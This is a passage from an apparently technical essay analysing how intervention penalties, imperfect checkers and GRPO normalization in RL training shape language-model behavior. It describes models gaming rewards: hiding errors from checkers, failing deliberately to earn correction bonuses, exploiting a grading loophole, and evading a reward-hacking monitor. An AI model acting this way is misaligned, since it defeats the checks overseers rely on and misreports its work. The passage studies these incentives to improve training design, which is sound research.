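This more likely happened because training put too much weight on following hints than because the policy failed deliberately. The teacher responds to every wrong answer, so δ is zero, and a policy can't gain by replacing a subtle error with a plain one, though it has little incentive to be right the first time. Suppose 60% of first answers are right and 95% of repairs succeed. With full reward for assisted answers, an honest first attempt has an expected reward of 0.98 and a deliberate failure 0.95. With the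 discount, the values are 0.83 and 0.57. Liu and colleagues also credit each answer separately, so a successful repair does not make the failed first answer more probable.

Designers can create the same incentive by rewarding improvement. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a model answers each problem twice with no outside help. The two answers earn rewards r₁ and r₂, each 1 if correct and 0 if not. To teach the model to fix its mistakes, the training adds a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁), with α ideally above 1. With α above 1, a wrong answer followed by a correct one earns 1 + α in total, more than the 2 earned by two correct answers. A model could therefore gain by getting the first answer wrong on purpose.

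The bonus did not teach the model to give wrong first answers on purpose. On a set of competition mathematics problems, first-answer accuracy was 60.0% with and without the bonus, while the bonus raised second-answer accuracy from 62.6% to 64.4%. Training may not find a behavior that the reward favors, especially when the behavior requires a model to give wrong answers to questions it can already solve.

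### Asking, erring and being seen to err

A penalty on calls discourages the policy from calling the checker, but not from making errors in work it has already decided to submit, because the penalty is the same whatever the checker finds. If repairs are perfect, a policy that is going to call anyway would even score higher by submitting a plainly wrong step (0.780) than a genuine attempt (0.748). A designer who penalizes calls to make the policy more careful is therefore relying on it to first stop calling and then learn to work without the checker.

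A penalty for interventions discourages errors directly, since the expected penalty for honest work is proportional to ε. Peng and colleagues found some support for this when they set the driving reward to zero, so the learner had only the expert's interventions and demonstrations to learn from. It still completed 79% of its test routes alone. The demonstrations contributed to this result, so it does not isolate the effect of the penalty.

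The penalty applies only to errors that the checker catches, so a policy can reduce it by making fewer errors or by making errors that are harder to detect. When an error would make the answer wrong, the accuracy reward strongly discourages hiding it. In the example, an error that is caught and repaired receives a reward of 0.78, while a missed one receives 0. Hiding an error increases the expected reward when a correction would raise the chance of a right answer by less than c, which is the reverse of the break-even condition.

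This can easily happen when the grader scores only the answer. In the Guided-GRPO dialogue about a theorem that does not exist, the policy's first answer was already the correct option. A flag on that turn could not have improved the answer and would have lowered the total training reward by 0.05, so the policy had nothing to gain from exposing its bad reasoning. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied monitors that penalize models for exploiting loopholes in their rewards. It found that frequent or heavy penalties can teach a model to avoid detection rather than stop exploiting the loopholes.

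### Charging by the size of the correction

A checker that replaces a step, instead of only flagging it, gives the designer something else to charge for: the distance between what the policy proposed and what the checker substituted. This is common in robotics, where actions are numbers such as a steering angle. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) names the squared distance as a usual choice:

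$$\text{charge} = \lambda_{size}\,\lVert a_{proposed}-a_{corrected}\rVert^2$$

A penalty based on the distance between the proposed and executed actions addresses a problem known as action aliasing. Suppose a safety system limits steering to 10° and the policy proposes 12° on one attempt and 40° on another. The system steers 10° both times, so the car moves identically and the policy gets the same reward. A fixed penalty for each intervention would discourage both proposals equally, even though 12° was nearly right. The squared distances are 4 and 900, so a penalty based on them shows which way to move.

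Scaling the penalty by the size of the correction helps most when the policy still triggers the checker on nearly every attempt, because a flat penalty is then almost the same for every attempt and gives little guidance. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) object to flat penalties because they ignore how unsafe the proposed action was. In their drone experiments, a penalty based on the squared distance between the proposed and corrected actions worked best.

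Flat penalties are also hard to set. In a simulated robot task in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a deduction of 0.01 per intervention left the number of interventions unchanged. A deduction of 0.1 led the agent to avoid interventions above all else, and its performance collapsed. Li and colleagues saw a similar collapse when they deducted a flat 1 for each human takeover, and the car never left its starting point. A policy that attempts nothing triggers no interventions, so a penalty that outweighs the reward for succeeding can make inactivity the best choice.

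Li and colleagues attribute their failure to timing. People react late, so the learner may already be steering away from danger when the person takes over, and the flat penalty then discourages the right action. They prefer a penalty of 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the learner's action and the person's. It is 0 if the actions point the same way and 2 if they are opposite, so a learner that is already doing what the person does receives almost no penalty. They apply it only to the first moment of each takeover, because the learner isn't driving after that. The cosine ignores magnitude, so a learner that brakes gently when the person brakes hard also receives no penalty.

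*Res-HIL* (2026), a method for training robots in delicate handling tasks, deals with timing by penalizing the steps just before a takeover, with the largest penalty on the last step. It penalizes only the first few takeovers in an attempt, so that the total penalty cannot outweigh the reward for finishing the task. Later takeovers therefore carry no penalty, and the reward gives a policy in serious trouble no reason to avoid another.

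Scaling the penalty with the size of the correction can also remove the incentive for deliberately weak steps. Suppose an honest slip is one unit from its correction and a plain error is three units away. If the penalty is 0.02 times the squared distance, it is still 0.02 for the slip but 0.18 for the plain error. In the earlier example with perfect repairs, the weak step is then worth 0.62 and the honest attempt 0.765, and the weak step would be worse at any error rate. The policy could still learn to make the smallest error that the checker is sure to catch. Squaring also makes the penalty for small corrections very low, so a policy could rely on the checker constantly as long as its errors stayed small.

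The method transfers poorly to written reasoning, where the size of an edit is a weak indicator of how serious the error is. Changing 2,756 to 2,776 alters one digit and determines whether the answer is right, while a harmless rewording can alter a whole line. A scaled penalty would need a checker that grades how much damage an error does. Guided-GRPO's binary score gives an arithmetic slip and a wholly invented argument the same penalty.

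## How the checker's own mistakes change the calculation

Checkers miss errors and also reject correct work. Sun and colleagues assume in their main theorem that false rejections are negligible, but in an appendix remark they consider them and give a condition that a checker must meet to be useful at all, even when the policy incurs no penalty for using it.

### When a free checker becomes a burden

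Let α be the false-rejection rate, the probability that the checker rejects a step that is right. As before, ε is the policy's error rate and δ is the checker's missed-error rate. In Sun and colleagues' model, a checked step ends up right in two cases: the policy gets it right and the checker approves it, or the policy gets it wrong and the checker corrects it. The total probability is

$$(1-\varepsilon)(1-\alpha)+\varepsilon(1-\delta)$$

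An unchecked step is right with probability 1 − ε, so the checker helps only if

$$\varepsilon(1-\delta) > (1-\varepsilon)\,\alpha$$

The left side is the share of steps that the policy gets wrong and the checker corrects, and the right side is the share that the policy gets right and the checker makes wrong.

Suppose the checker misses 20% of errors and rejects 5% of correct steps. If the policy is right 80% of the time, then in 1,000 steps the checker repairs 160 of the 200 errors and spoils 40 of the 800 correct steps, which raises accuracy to 92%. If the policy is right 95% of the time, the same checker repairs 40 errors and spoils 47.5 correct steps on average, so accuracy falls to 94.25%. When a solution needs ten such steps, the chance of getting them all right drops from 59.9% to 55.3%.

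If the policy also pays a relative cost c for each call, a call pays when ε(1 − δ) − (1 − ε)α > c. Solving for the error rate gives

$$\varepsilon > \frac{c+\alpha}{1-\delta+\alpha}$$

With δ = 0.2, the break-even points are:

| False-rejection rate (α) | Relative cost (c) | Break-even error rate | Step accuracy at which calling stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.025 | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 8.8% | 91.2% |
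| 0.05 | 0 | 5.9% | 94.1% |

The last row has no intervention penalty, but a policy that is right more than 94.1% of the time still does better without the checker. This effect therefore doesn't require a penalty, unlike the appendix's argument that the incentive to rely on the checker reverses.

False rejections also mean that an always-on checker that penalizes only interventions can hurt a sufficiently accurate policy. With α = 0, an honest attempt with such a checker beat an unchecked one at every error rate. With α = 0.05, each repair adds λ_acc − λ_pen to the reward, and each spoiled step subtracts λ_acc + λ_pen. At c = 0.025, the checker therefore lowers the expected reward of any policy that is right more than 93.8% of the time.

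The model can overstate the harm from false rejections because it counts every one as a failure, even though a policy can read the objection and keep its correct step. If h is the probability that a false rejection leads to a wrong result, αh replaces α in the break-even formula. For example, if the policy gives up a correct step in only one of five false rejections, a checker with no intervention penalty helps until the policy is right 98.8% of the time, instead of 94.1%.

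### Overriding a step and choosing among samples

Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Learn from What We HAVE*, derived a criterion that does not depend on the policy's skill. Their robots handle objects whose behavior is not visible in advance, such as a door that might open by pushing or by pulling. A generator proposes several actions, a verifier scores each one, and the robot takes the highest-scoring action, breaking ties at random. In simulated trials of opening closed objects, the robot failed 2% of the time, compared with 20% for a generator that saw the same history of past attempts but had no verifier.

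For actions and verdicts that are simply right or wrong, they proved that choosing among two or more proposals beats taking a single one exactly when the verifier's accuracies on good and bad actions add up to more than 1. In the notation used here, the condition is (1 − α) + (1 − δ) > 1, or α + δ < 1. The generator only has to be sometimes right and sometimes wrong. If the generator and the verifier are each right 90% of the time, choosing between two proposals raises the success rate from 90% to 97%.

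The checker with α = 0.05 and δ = 0.2 passes this test easily, with a sum of 1.75, yet it harmed the policy that was right 95% of the time. Whether it helps or harms that policy depends on what replaces a rejected step. In 1,000 steps by that policy, the checker rejects 87.5 on average, of which 47.5 are right and 40 are wrong. If nobody acts on the rejections, 54% of those steps are right. In Sun and colleagues' model, the right ones become failures and the wrong ones become successes, so 46% end up right. If the same policy instead makes one fresh attempt at each rejected step, 95% of those attempts are right, which raises overall accuracy to 98.6%.

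One expression covers both cases. If ρ is the probability that a caught error ends in a right step, the checker changes accuracy by

$$\varepsilon(1-\delta)\rho-(1-\varepsilon)\alpha h$$

Sun and colleagues set both ρ and h to 1. If the policy draws a fresh sample instead, ρ is its accuracy, 1 − ε, and h is its error rate, ε, so the change becomes ε(1 − ε)(1 − δ − α). The sign of the change depends only on the checker, but its size shrinks as the policy improves, so the policy's accuracy matters once checking has a cost. At a relative cost of 0.025, checking and redrawing is no longer worthwhile once the policy reaches 96.5% accuracy.

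In Guided-GRPO, the policy reads a comment on its step and then rewrites the step, which differs from both an override and a fresh sample. A good comment can make the policy more likely to repair a wrong step than a fresh attempt would, but a mistaken comment can make it abandon a correct step that it would have got right again on a second try.

Gupta and Joshi collected measured error rates for several verifiers. The table applies the two criteria to three of these verifiers, assuming that checking is free and, as in Sun and colleagues' model, that every false rejection causes a failure. The rates come from judging whole answers, so they are only a rough guide to error rates on single steps.

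| Verifier | False rejections (α) | Missed errors (δ) | Sum of the two accuracies | Policy accuracy above which overriding hurts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program, MATH-500 problems | 10.4% | 0% | 1.90 | 90.6% |
| Language model, MATH-500 problems | 16.2% | 33.6% | 1.50 | 80.4% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a trained scoring model | 39.2% | 2.0% | 1.59 | 71.4% |

All three checkers are good enough to choose among samples from any policy. But none of them, not even the program that never accepts a wrong answer, should override a policy that is right 95% of the time.

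### Two kinds of failure in the dialogues

Sun and colleagues describe two ways in which their trained checker fails. In the first, misguided correction, the checker perceives something that is not in the image and steers the policy to a wrong answer. Their example is the problem about baseballs in four buckets, where the correct total is 20. After the checker flagged the policy's opening question, the policy stated that each bucket held six balls. The checker confirmed this count, prompted the policy to multiply it by four, and accepted 24 as the answer.

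The policy made the miscount in this dialogue, so this is an example of a missed error that the checker then endorsed. The checker also got the scores backwards, giving 0 to the harmless question and 1 to the miscount that made the attempt fail. Under the training reward, the attempt would earn about 0.17, and the only deduction for an intervention would fall on the harmless question.

In the second type of failure, the checker rejects a valid alternative solution. In a circle problem, the policy correctly found an angle of 40° using an isosceles triangle. The checker scored the turn 0 and rejected the claim that two angles were equal, although its own explanation relied on equal arcs, which imply equal angles. The policy then derived 40° again using the checker's method.

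That false rejection did not change the answer, so h was zero in this case, but Sun and colleagues' formula would count it as a failure. The rejection still used up a turn, and in training the flag would carry a penalty. Over many attempts, such flags would train the policy to prefer the checker's method over equally good ones.

The benchmark results suggest that a poor checker can lower a model's score. On the geometry problems in MathVista, a benchmark of visual mathematics, the original model scored 67.3% alone, 63.5% with an untrained copy of itself as the checker, and 70.7% with the trained checker. The harm did not extend to the algebra problems, where both checkers raised the score by more than five points.

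### Fewer errors or fewer detected errors

A checker that makes both kinds of mistake flags a step with probability

$$\varepsilon(1-\delta)+(1-\varepsilon)\alpha$$

The expected intervention penalty is proportional to the flag rate, so a policy can lower it by the same amount either by making fewer errors or by making errors that are harder to detect. Suppose the policy's error rate is 20% and the checker's error rates are the same as before (δ = 0.2, α = 0.05). The checker then flags 20% of steps. If the policy halves its error rate, the flag rate drops to 12.5%. If the policy instead makes just as many errors but they are harder to detect, so that δ rises from 0.2 to 0.575, the flag rate also drops to 12.5%. In the override model, the accuracy of checked steps is 93.5% in the first case and 84.5% in the second.

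Because of false rejections, even a policy that never errs is flagged and penalized on 5% of its steps. It can avoid these penalties only by writing in a form that the checker accepts. Gupta and Joshi report an extreme case in which a verifier rejected correct answers written in English and the policy learned to answer in Chinese. The policy was then flagged less often, without becoming more skilled or making new errors.

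The checker may also miss more errors because a better policy makes subtler ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that, without access to reference answers, caught 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones. If α stayed at 5%, that drop would mean a free checker starts to do more harm than good at a policy accuracy of 77.3% instead of 93.2%. The measurement used fixed models, so it does not show that training causes the same drop.

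*Steering RL Training*, a project that Neel Nanda and Josh Engels advised, tested a penalty on flagged behavior. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on programming problems and left a loophole that let the model interfere with its own grading. Without a countermeasure, the trained model exploited the loophole 79% of the time. The researchers then added a monitor and, whenever it flagged an attempt, subtracted as much reward as a correct solution earns. They repeated each setup three times.

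With an exact monitor, exploitation fell to about 0%. When the researchers flipped 10% of that monitor's verdicts at random, exploitation averaged 15%, because the model still learned the exploit in one of the three runs. Another monitor read the model's internal activations and was right only 80% of the time during training, yet exploitation stayed at 0%. Overall accuracy was therefore a poor predictor of how well a monitor would prevent exploitation. It better predicted how much the model's programming would suffer, since less accurate monitors penalized more innocent attempts.

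In the runs that learned to exploit the loophole, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points over the course of training, as would be expected if errors became harder to detect. The researchers also saw possible signs of evasion, such as much longer responses in one run, but they had too few runs to establish the cause.

The run that got past the 90%-accurate monitor also shows how missed exploits weaken a penalty. If the monitor misses one exploit in ten and the penalty only cancels the reward, an exploit still earns a tenth of the full reward on average. Most honest attempts at hard problems fail and earn nothing for correctness, so exploits can score above the group average, and GRPO then reinforces them. To prevent this, the penalty would have to exceed the reward by at least a ninth.

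In Guided-GRPO, flags became rarer during training while accuracy rose. With the trained checker attached, the original policy scored 47.2% on MathVerse, a set of math problems with diagrams, and the trained policy scored 51.1%. So at least part of the drop in flags is probably due to the policy making fewer errors. We can't tell from the final answers whether flawed reasoning behind correct answers also became rarer or only became harder to detect.

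### Reward that rises while correctness falls

Most 2026 studies of verifier error examine graders that determine most or all of the reward. The checker in Guided-GRPO controls only a small part of the reward, so similar mistakes should reduce accuracy less. They matter more for reasoning quality, which only the checker scores.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when training on an imperfect grader makes a policy worse. Let p be the probability that the grader accepts an answer and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the grader accepts every correct answer, the average reward is p and the true accuracy is p(1 − q). With dots for rates of change, accuracy falls while reward rises when

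$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p$$

The left side is the accuracy lost because a larger share of accepted answers is wrong, and the right side is the accuracy gained because more answers are accepted. For example, if the acceptance rate p rises from 0.60 to 0.90 while the share of accepted answers that are wrong, q, rises from 0.20 to 0.50, accuracy drops from 48% to 45%.

Researchers tested this on a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, which had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The grader checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint that was right in those two digits and wrong elsewhere. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the grader accepted 99.4% of the model's answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The setup made failure easy, because the hint supplied a shortcut and the researchers had first fine-tuned the model on examples, 30% of which used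 it. In a simpler simulated task, whether accuracy improved depended on the starting mixture. Accuracy rose along with reward when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start, but fell throughout training when half were wrong.

Moya and colleagues also proved that the training record cannot show whether this is happening. Two tasks can share a grader whose accepted answers are all correct in one task but sometimes wrong in the other. The grader returns the same verdicts in both, so the policy receives the same rewards and changes in the same way, and no analysis of the records can tell the tasks apart. Likewise, finding out why a flag rate is falling requires separate evidence about correctness.

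Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, tested explanations, which are closer to the step-by-step reasoning that a checker reads. A four-billion-parameter model had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. Because the rules were a program, the researchers could compute exactly which features of the request determined the decision. They trained the model for 150 steps against a score based on this exact computation and against seven kinds of degraded verifier.

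One degraded verifier rewarded explanations that listed enough features to determine the decision, but did not penalize them for including irrelevant features. The model learned to pad its lists, and one explanation from late in training cited eight features when three were enough. In one run, the verifier's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact score raised the true score to an average of 0.871.

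### Random and exploitable errors

Not all errors mislead training in this way. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, modeled a grader that makes mistakes at random. They found that the direction of learning depends only on the sign of

$$J = 1-\alpha-\delta$$

The policy improves when J is positive and gets worse when J is negative. The condition J > 0 is the same as Li and colleagues' criterion for robots, because GRPO also compares fresh attempts by one policy. The grader therefore only has to score right answers higher than wrong ones on average.

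In the model, a smaller positive J slows learning without changing the final result, but real training stops before reaching that point. In Rad and colleagues' programming experiments at J = 0.3, as reported by Gupta and Joshi, accuracy reached 16.0% when most mistakes were false rejections and 14.6% when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8% with an exact grader.

Errors can do much more harm when they follow a pattern that the policy can learn. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on sums of decimal numbers and introduced specific faults into an exact grader. Random mistakes and patterned false rejections mostly delayed learning. When the grader accepted answers that were only close, nearly every attempt earned full reward by about step 50, and accuracy leveled off because the rewards no longer distinguished good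 attempts from bad.

In another experiment, the grader accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. Training with an exact grader gave 85.6% accuracy. When the chosen word was a polite opening, accuracy leveled off at 64.3%. When it was a word that led the model to write code with invented output, accuracy collapsed to 0.6%. The grader's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. In one comparison, accepting near misses on both sides of the true answer only stalled learning, while accepting a smaller set skewed to one side caused a collapse.

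A real grader's faults can be fairly harmless if the policy has no easy way to exploit them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied programming tests that let some faulty programs pass. Across three model families, the share of reward going to wrong programs did not grow during training. However, the average error rate concealed that close to half of the undeserved reward in one run went to programs with real bugs, and that these were concentrated in particular tasks.

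### Audits and more accurate checkers

An audit supplies the missing evidence by checking whether some of the accepted answers are correct. Moya and colleagues used audits to adjust each training update, lowering the probability of known wrong answers without slowing the rise in acceptance. In the digit task, accuracy reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them. Their method assumes the grader never rejects correct answers, so it does not address false rejections.

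Audits can also take place before training. Arunkumar and colleagues gave each verifier pairs of explanations of known quality and counted how often it preferred the worse one. This error rate, together with whether the verifier scored too high or too low overall, predicted which kind of failure training would produce. Per unit of ranking error that reached the updates, verifiers that scored too high did 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too low. In a second implementation the ratio was 3.2, but the interval ran from 1.0 to 10.5, so there is better evidence that scoring too high does more damage than there is for how much more. The damage was also much smaller in that implementation.

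More accurate verifiers help less than their test scores suggest. Gupta and Joshi cite one that classified answers far better than a standard program but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. Occasional use of an exact grader doesn't fully solve the problem either. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using one every tenth step meant that learning was delayed instead of reaching a plateau, but preventing collapse took an exact grader every second step. A better problem-solver also isn't necessarily a better checker. When Sun and colleagues used saved copies of their policy as the checker, the copy from step 240 of training gave a MathVerse score of 49.4%, about the same as the 49.6% from the untrained copy.

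Arunkumar and colleagues recommend a verifier that errs towards rejection when an exact one isn't available. That is sensible for a reward but risky for a checker that advises a skilled policy. In Sun and colleagues' model, if the policy is right 95% of the time, each extra percentage point of false rejections lowers step accuracy by 0.95 points, while each extra point of missed errors lowers it by only 0.05. Guided-GRPO uses the same checker to set the reward and to advise the policy, so a stricter checker would catch more errors but also dispute more correct steps. A designer could separate the two uses by deducting reward for every suspected error and showing the policy an objection only when the checker is confident.

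## From expected reward to training updates

The break-even conditions so far compare expected rewards, which average over every attempt the policy might make. Training updates, however, are based on only a few sampled attempts at each problem. This affects how quickly training responds to a penalty, and with GRPO it can even push the policy toward behavior with a lower expected reward.

### How fast a habit of consulting changes

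Suppose the policy consults the checker with probability p and otherwise works alone. Language models set such probabilities through scores that can take any value, so write p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the score that training adjusts. The expected reward is

$$J = p\,\mathbb{E}[R_{help}] + (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[R_{alone}]$$

The slope of J with respect to p is ΔJ, the advantage of relying on the checker. The slope of p with respect to z is p(1 − p). Multiplying the two gives the update:

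$$\frac{dJ}{dz} = p(1-p)\,\Delta J$$

The post *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, by the alignment research group Geodesic, derives the update for any number of options. The update to an option's score is the probability of sampling it times its advantage over the policy's current average. With two options, consulting has an advantage of (1 − p)ΔJ, and multiplying by p gives the expression above.

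The update has the same sign as ΔJ, so it agrees with the break-even condition. Its speed depends on p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the policy consults half the time, 0.09 at 90% and 0.0099 at 99%. Suppose consulting now lowers expected reward, and ΔJ stays at the same negative value while p falls from 99% to 50%. Even with exact updates, the fall from 99% to 90% takes about 88% of the training time.

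Real updates are computed from samples, and at p = 0.99 only about 8% of groups of eight attempts include an unaided one (1 − 0.99⁸). The other 92% provide no comparison between consulting the checker and working alone. When a group does include an unaided attempt, that attempt's result is mostly noise. In the earlier example, where the policy is right 94% of the time alone and 95% with a correction, relying on the checker lowered expected reward by 0.012. The accuracy reward of a single unaided attempt has a standard deviation of 0.19, about 16 times as large. Reducing the noise to the size of the difference would require averaging about 250 unaided attempts, and a policy that consults 99% of the time would have to make about 25,000 attempts to produce that many.

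A policy that almost never calls the checker also gets only a small update towards calling, even when a call would help a lot. Suppose a call would raise its accuracy from 30% to 80% at a penalty of 0.02, so that ΔJ is 0.48. At p = 0.01 the update, p(1 − p)ΔJ, is about 0.0048, the same as for a policy that calls half the time and gains only 0.019 from a call. If the policy never calls, it gets no update towards calling, however much a call would help.

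Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, built a task with this property. To write to a protected file, an agent first had to read an access-control file and request permission. If it skipped either step, the system reported success but wrote nothing. The untrained model never read the access-control file, even with the rule in its instructions. Because reward can reinforce only behavior that the policy tries, every method that relied on reward alone ended at zero success. Adding one demonstration to the training led to perfect success on new instances of the task.

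In Guided-GRPO the policy can't choose whether the checker reads a step, but the formula applies to any choice between two options, such as writing a careful step or a deliberately weak one. If weak steps are already rare, a penalty removes the remaining ones slowly.

### How a habit becomes entrenched

The same formula explains how reliance can grow even when the reward doesn't favor it. Suppose consulting and working alone earn equal reward, and the policy also has a worse option, such as guessing. Both good options then have the same advantage over the average, but the more common one gets the larger update because the policy samples it more. Geodesic proves that under exact updates, the ratio between the two keeps shifting toward whichever was more common at the start. In simulations with sampled updates, runs that started with both equally common settled on different mixtures, which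 varied more with small batches and large steps. The simulations have three options and no language model, so they suggest a mechanism but don't show how strong it is in practice. This mechanism may account for some of the rise in tool calls that researchers see when they reward only the final answer.

*Physics of RL* adds learning to a toy model of this kind. The model has two ways of reasoning, each with its own skill that improves in proportion to how often the policy uses it. With a checker, a policy that consults 99% of the time would get 99 times as much practice with help as without. Its unaided accuracy then stagnates, so the accuracy gain from consulting stays large and the break-even condition continues to favor help. The model assumes that practice in one mode does not improve the other, which *Physics of RL* calls probably unrealistic. The policy would do most of the arithmetic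 in a checked solution the same way on its own, so a checker should cause less stagnation than the model implies.

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues try to base such arguments on measurements. They ask why some traits of a model become more common during reinforcement learning and which training pressures are responsible. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, expresses those pressures as quantities that can be measured and compared, and they tested it on several training pipelines. Reliance on a checker is a trait in this sense, and a similar analysis could separate growth due to reward from growth due to its head start.

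### A small penalty in a group of right answers

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation changes how much a penalty matters.

Suppose eight ten-turn attempts are scored with the Guided-GRPO reward, and all have the right answer and format. Four have no flags and receive 1.00. The other four have one flag each, which lowers the reward by 0.01 to 0.99. The mean is 0.995 and every attempt is 0.005 away from it, so the standard deviation is 0.005. The advantages are +1 for the attempts without flags and −1 for the others.

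Now take eight attempts with no flags, four right and four wrong. They earn 1.0 and 0.2, so every attempt is 0.4 from the mean, the standard deviation is 0.4, and the advantages are again +1 and −1. A flag that costs one-eightieth as much as a wrong answer has moved the policy just as hard. A penalty of 0.0001 would have had almost the same effect. (Sun and colleagues add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but if that constant were 0.0001, the advantages in the first group would still be about ±0.98.)

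An uneven split makes the effect stronger. If all eight attempts in a group are right and only one has a flag, the flagged attempt gets an advantage of −2.65. Training then discourages it more strongly than a wrong answer in a group where six of eight are right, which gets −1.73.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a study from the chipmaker NVIDIA, give a smaller example. Two attempts can each earn two rewards worth 1 point. Whether the totals are 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2, GRPO assigns advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. (The figure is 0.71 because they divide by one less than the number of attempts when they calculate the standard deviation.)

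The variance of the rewards shows when the penalty cancels. For attempts of equal length, with N the number of flags,

$$\operatorname{Var}(R)=\lambda_{acc}^2\operatorname{Var}(\text{correct})+\lambda_{pen}^2\operatorname{Var}(N)-2\lambda_{acc}\lambda_{pen}\operatorname{Cov}(\text{correct},N)$$

If all answers in the group are right, or all are wrong, the first and last terms are zero. The standard deviation of the reward is then λ_pen times the standard deviation of the flags, so dividing by it removes λ_pen from the advantage. In a group with both right and wrong answers, the first term dominates. *Act Wisely* uses this expansion to explain why a mild penalty on tool use fails to curb overuse, because differences in accuracy outweigh the penalty. With four right answers and four wrong ones, and half of each flagged, a flag lowers an attempt's advantage by 0.01/0.4, or 0.025. In the group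 of eight right answers, a flag lowered it by 2, 80 times as much.

The weight of the penalty therefore depends on how often groups are unanimous. The table assumes eight independent attempts at problems of equal difficulty.

| Accuracy | All eight right | All eight wrong | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 66% | 34% |
| 20% | 0% | 17% | 83% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 99% |
| 80% | 17% | 0% | 83% |
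| 95% | 66% | 0% | 34% |
| 99% | 92% | 0% | 8% |

If four of the eight attempts in every group are flagged, regardless of whether they are right, a flag lowers an attempt's advantage by 0.04 on average at 50% accuracy and by 1.34 at 95%, so the penalty becomes about thirty times as strong with no change to the reward. Real problems vary in difficulty, which makes groups that are all right or all wrong even more common. For example, if the policy always solves half the problems and solves the other half 50% of the time, its average accuracy is 75% and half of its groups are all right. With the same average accuracy on equally difficult problems, only 10% of groups would be all right.

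So under GRPO, a small fixed penalty has little effect while the policy is learning the task and a large effect once most answers are right. Sun and colleagues predict a similar pattern from their break-even condition, but theirs has a different cause and begins at a different accuracy.

### When the update contradicts the threshold

Dividing by the standard deviation can also reverse the direction of training. Suppose each call to the checker is penalized 0.01 and always leads to the right answer, while the policy alone is right 85% of the time. Calling then improves accuracy by 15 percentage points, more than the 1.25 needed to break even, and raises expected reward by 0.11.

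Suppose each group contains four attempts with a call and four without. In 52% of groups, all four unaided attempts succeed. The calls then add only a penalty, so the attempts with a call get −1 and the unaided ones get +1, a gap of 2 against calling. In the remaining groups, at least one unaided attempt fails, which favors calling, but usually by much less. With a single failure, that attempt gets most of the negative signal, and the average gap in favor of calling is only about 0.7. Averaged over all groups, the gap is 0.65 against calling. Training therefore pushes the policy to work alone, even though this lowers its expected reward.

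In this example, training starts to push the policy towards working alone when its unaided accuracy reaches about 75%, whereas the break-even condition puts that point at 98.75%. If the policy calls so often that a typical comparison has one unaided attempt and seven with calls, the push starts at 50%, because a right unaided attempt gets +2.65 and a wrong one gets −2.65. A smaller penalty hardly helps, because its size cancels out in the groups that cause the early push.

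On hard problems, the attempts in a group often all fail instead of all succeeding. Suppose the policy solves a problem 2% of the time alone and 10% with a call. A call multiplies its chances by five and raises expected reward by 0.054. But with four attempts of each kind, all eight fail in 61% of groups, and there the attempts without a call get +1 because they failed without incurring the penalty. On average, training again pushes firmly against calling. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, warn in general terms that a uniform penalty on tool use may suppress useful exploration on the problems that need tools most.

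With an always-on checker, GRPO can also reward undetected errors when every answer in a group is wrong. An attempt with no flags is then one whose error the checker missed, and it gets a positive advantage if the other attempts have flags. The policy learns to make this kind of error on the problems it finds hardest, where it has the fewest right answers to learn from.

### Penalties that teach when outcomes cannot

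Li and Shi treat the same effect as an opportunity. An outcome reward provides no training signal when every attempt in a group fails, which is common early in training, or when every attempt succeeds, which is common late. A penalty for a specific bad action can still distinguish between attempts in these groups if only some of them include that action.

The method gives each bad action a penalty on the words that produced it, and each required precaution a small credit. It normalizes these signals separately from the outcome reward. On simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks, models trained only on outcomes solved the tasks but broke a rule in nearly every attempt, for example by changing a file without reading it. With the added signals, almost every attempt was free of violations and success stayed high. On TerminalBench, where agents type real commands, the signals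 reduced violations from 3.71 to 0.66 per attempt across five runs with a four-billion-parameter model. Success was 12.2% without the penalty and 9.7% with it, a difference well within the variation between runs. However, the model rarely succeeded in either case, so this result is weak evidence about whether the penalty hurts success.

They also counted "dead" updates, in which every attempt in the group failed with the same reward. On a chained file-handling task, 65% of updates were dead with outcome rewards alone. DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards groups whose attempts all receive the same reward and samples new ones, reduced this to 54% but had to generate 5.6 times as many attempts. Combining penalties with credits for verified progress reduced it to 8%. In software repair, an eight-billion-parameter model that solved essentially nothing learned to edit code and run tests more often,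 but still fixed no bugs. Part of that increase was inevitable because training rewarded some of those actions.

These results only partly apply to intervention penalties. Li and Shi chose rules that don't affect whether the task succeeds, so discouraging violations in a group of failures does no harm. Asking for help often does affect success, so penalizing it can remove the behavior that would have produced the first right answer. They found a severe form of this, the "inaction trap", which resembles the case of the simulated car that never left its starting point. When they trained with the penalty and no outcome reward, success fell to zero in every run. In a group where every answer is wrong, the penalty is likewise the only signal, even though the reward formula still includes accuracy.

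### Changing the normalization

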